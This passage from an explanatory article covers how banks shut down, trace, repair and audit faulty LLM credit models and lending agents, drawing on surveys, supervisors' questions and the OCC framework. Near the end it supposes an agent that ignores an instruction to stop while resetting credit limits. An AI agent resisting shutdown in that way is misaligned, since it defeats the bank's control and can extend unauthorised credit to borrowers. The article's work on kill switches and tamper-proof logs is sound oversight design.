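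Many banks seem unready to shut down a faulty AI system. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* reports that in a June 2026 survey of 230 banking professionals by the software company Wolters Kluwer, 72% named either shutdown procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. That figure combines two problems, and respondents may still be prepared in the area they ranked lowest. It therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion of CIMCON, a vendor, that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty system.

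A stop button is of little use if the bank can't lend without the model. The example bank can go back to its old scorecard only if somebody has kept the scorecard's data and calibration up to date. The scorecard also needs a source of revenue and debt figures other than the suspended LLM. Officers need practice working without the LLM too. Kellogg and colleagues warn that an LLM is hard to take offline once staff have lost their skills, and recommend that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. The bank could have officers work without the LLM for one day each quarter and record how many loans they complete. A lender that handles 500 files a day with two reviewers couldn't replace the LLM with people, so its fallback has to include slower decisions or a temporary limit on applications.

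In October, Khaleej Times reported that European supervisors wanted euro-zone banks to map their use of AI, including by third parties, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said that significant gaps remained at some firms.

### Finding and correcting every affected decision

After stopping the model, the bank has to work out when the fault began. To be safe, it should assume that every result since the last clean replay run is suspect. That leaves about 40 applications to check if replays run nightly, and about 200 if they run weekly. If the bank has no replay set and finds the fault only through early arrears four months later, it has more than 3,000 to check.

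Suppose it has 200. The bank scores them again with a repaired model and compares the decisions:

| | Should have approved | Should have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approved | 130 | 10 |
| Bank refused | 14 | 46 |

The bank should contact the 14 wrongly refused borrowers first, because they may be about to accept a more expensive loan elsewhere. It should offer to reconsider them without a new application. It can't simply cancel the ten loans it should have refused, but it can set aside more money for them and watch them closely.

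The other 176 decisions were right, but they still need checking. Some of the 130 approved borrowers may be paying too much interest because their PDs were too high, and the bank owes those borrowers a lower rate and a refund. Some of the 46 refusal letters may give a reason that came from the faulty score. The caterer with high card utilisation, for instance, may have received a letter citing missed payments that never happened. If so, the bank should send a corrected letter, even though it would refuse the loan again.

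The bank also has to trace where else it used the wrong PDs, such as in credit limits, reserves and monitoring reports. The search has to include files that an officer approved, since the officer saw the wrong PD before deciding.

### Repair and proof before restart

The repair depends on the cause. The bank can restore an old prompt or a retrieved document in minutes. If the supplier has changed its LLM, the bank can ask for the previous version, but the supplier may have withdrawn it. The bank then has a new model to validate, even if the product has kept its name. Training is the better remedy if officers are using the output incorrectly.

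A repaired model should pass the replay set, but passing isn't enough, because the set didn't prevent the original fault. The bank should add the cases that exposed the fault to the set, then check that the faulty version fails on them and the repaired one passes. Without running the faulty version, the bank can't be sure that the new cases test for the right problem. Any change that moved the PDs also requires another calibration test.

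The bank can then run the repaired score for a week or two while officers keep using the fallback. After that, it can return the score to use, starting with a small share of applications. Someone who didn't make the repair should approve the restart. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks test suspension, recovery and remediation for more consequential uses. A rehearsal can reveal practical problems, such as nobody having the password for the old scorecard.

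### What the logs must hold

All this depends on records. For a conventional scorecard, the inputs and the version of the formula are enough, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Rerunning an LLM might not reproduce the original PD, so the log has to preserve the output as well. For each application, it should contain:

- The documents as they were that day, and the figures that the LLM extracted from them.
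- The full prompt, including every retrieved passage. A link to an industry report is not enough, because someone may update the report.
- The model version that the supplier reported, the settings, the time and the fingerprints of the bank's own files.
- The LLM's complete answer, and each later step that changed it, such as the calibration curve.
- What the officer saw, changed and decided, and the letter that the applicant received.

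The bank should be able to search these records in both directions. When an applicant complains, the bank starts with one file and reconstructs the PD. When it finds a fault, it starts with a prompt version or a retrieved report and lists every file where it was used. Many logs support only the first search, because the model version is in one system and the loan decision in another.

Nobody who can change the model should be able to edit or delete its logs. Otherwise, an employee who tampers with the settings can also remove the evidence. The logs contain borrowers' confidential accounts, so the bank has to restrict who can read them. The bank should keep the logs at least until it knows how the loans turned out.

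### What US supervisors asked about agents

Shutdown and records are more urgent for agents because agents act before anybody reviews the result. By June 2026, US supervisors were asking banks about "kill switches", subcontractors and contingency plans, according to The Daily Record (2026). The October questions about agents, mentioned earlier, went beyond limits and shutdown. According to Khaleej Times, supervisors also asked banks of all sizes how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can clearly track and audit agents' decisions, and what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority. The unnamed sources behind both reports said supervisors were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

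The OCC's framework, published three weeks later, covers many of the same topics. National Law Review reports that it includes keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions and having procedures to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. It advises banks to prepare to revoke agents' access and preserve their prompts and activity logs.

The bank must be able to stop the agent that resets business credit limits overnight, even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. The bank should be able to cancel the agent's access to the lending system without relying on the agent, and clear any queued changes. It should also measure how long this takes. If the agent changes 10,000 limits in four hours and cancelling its access takes ten minutes, about 400 more changes will go through. If each raises a limit by $5,000, they will add about $2 million of credit. The log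 must record each borrower's old and new limits so that staff can restore the old limit before the borrower draws the money.
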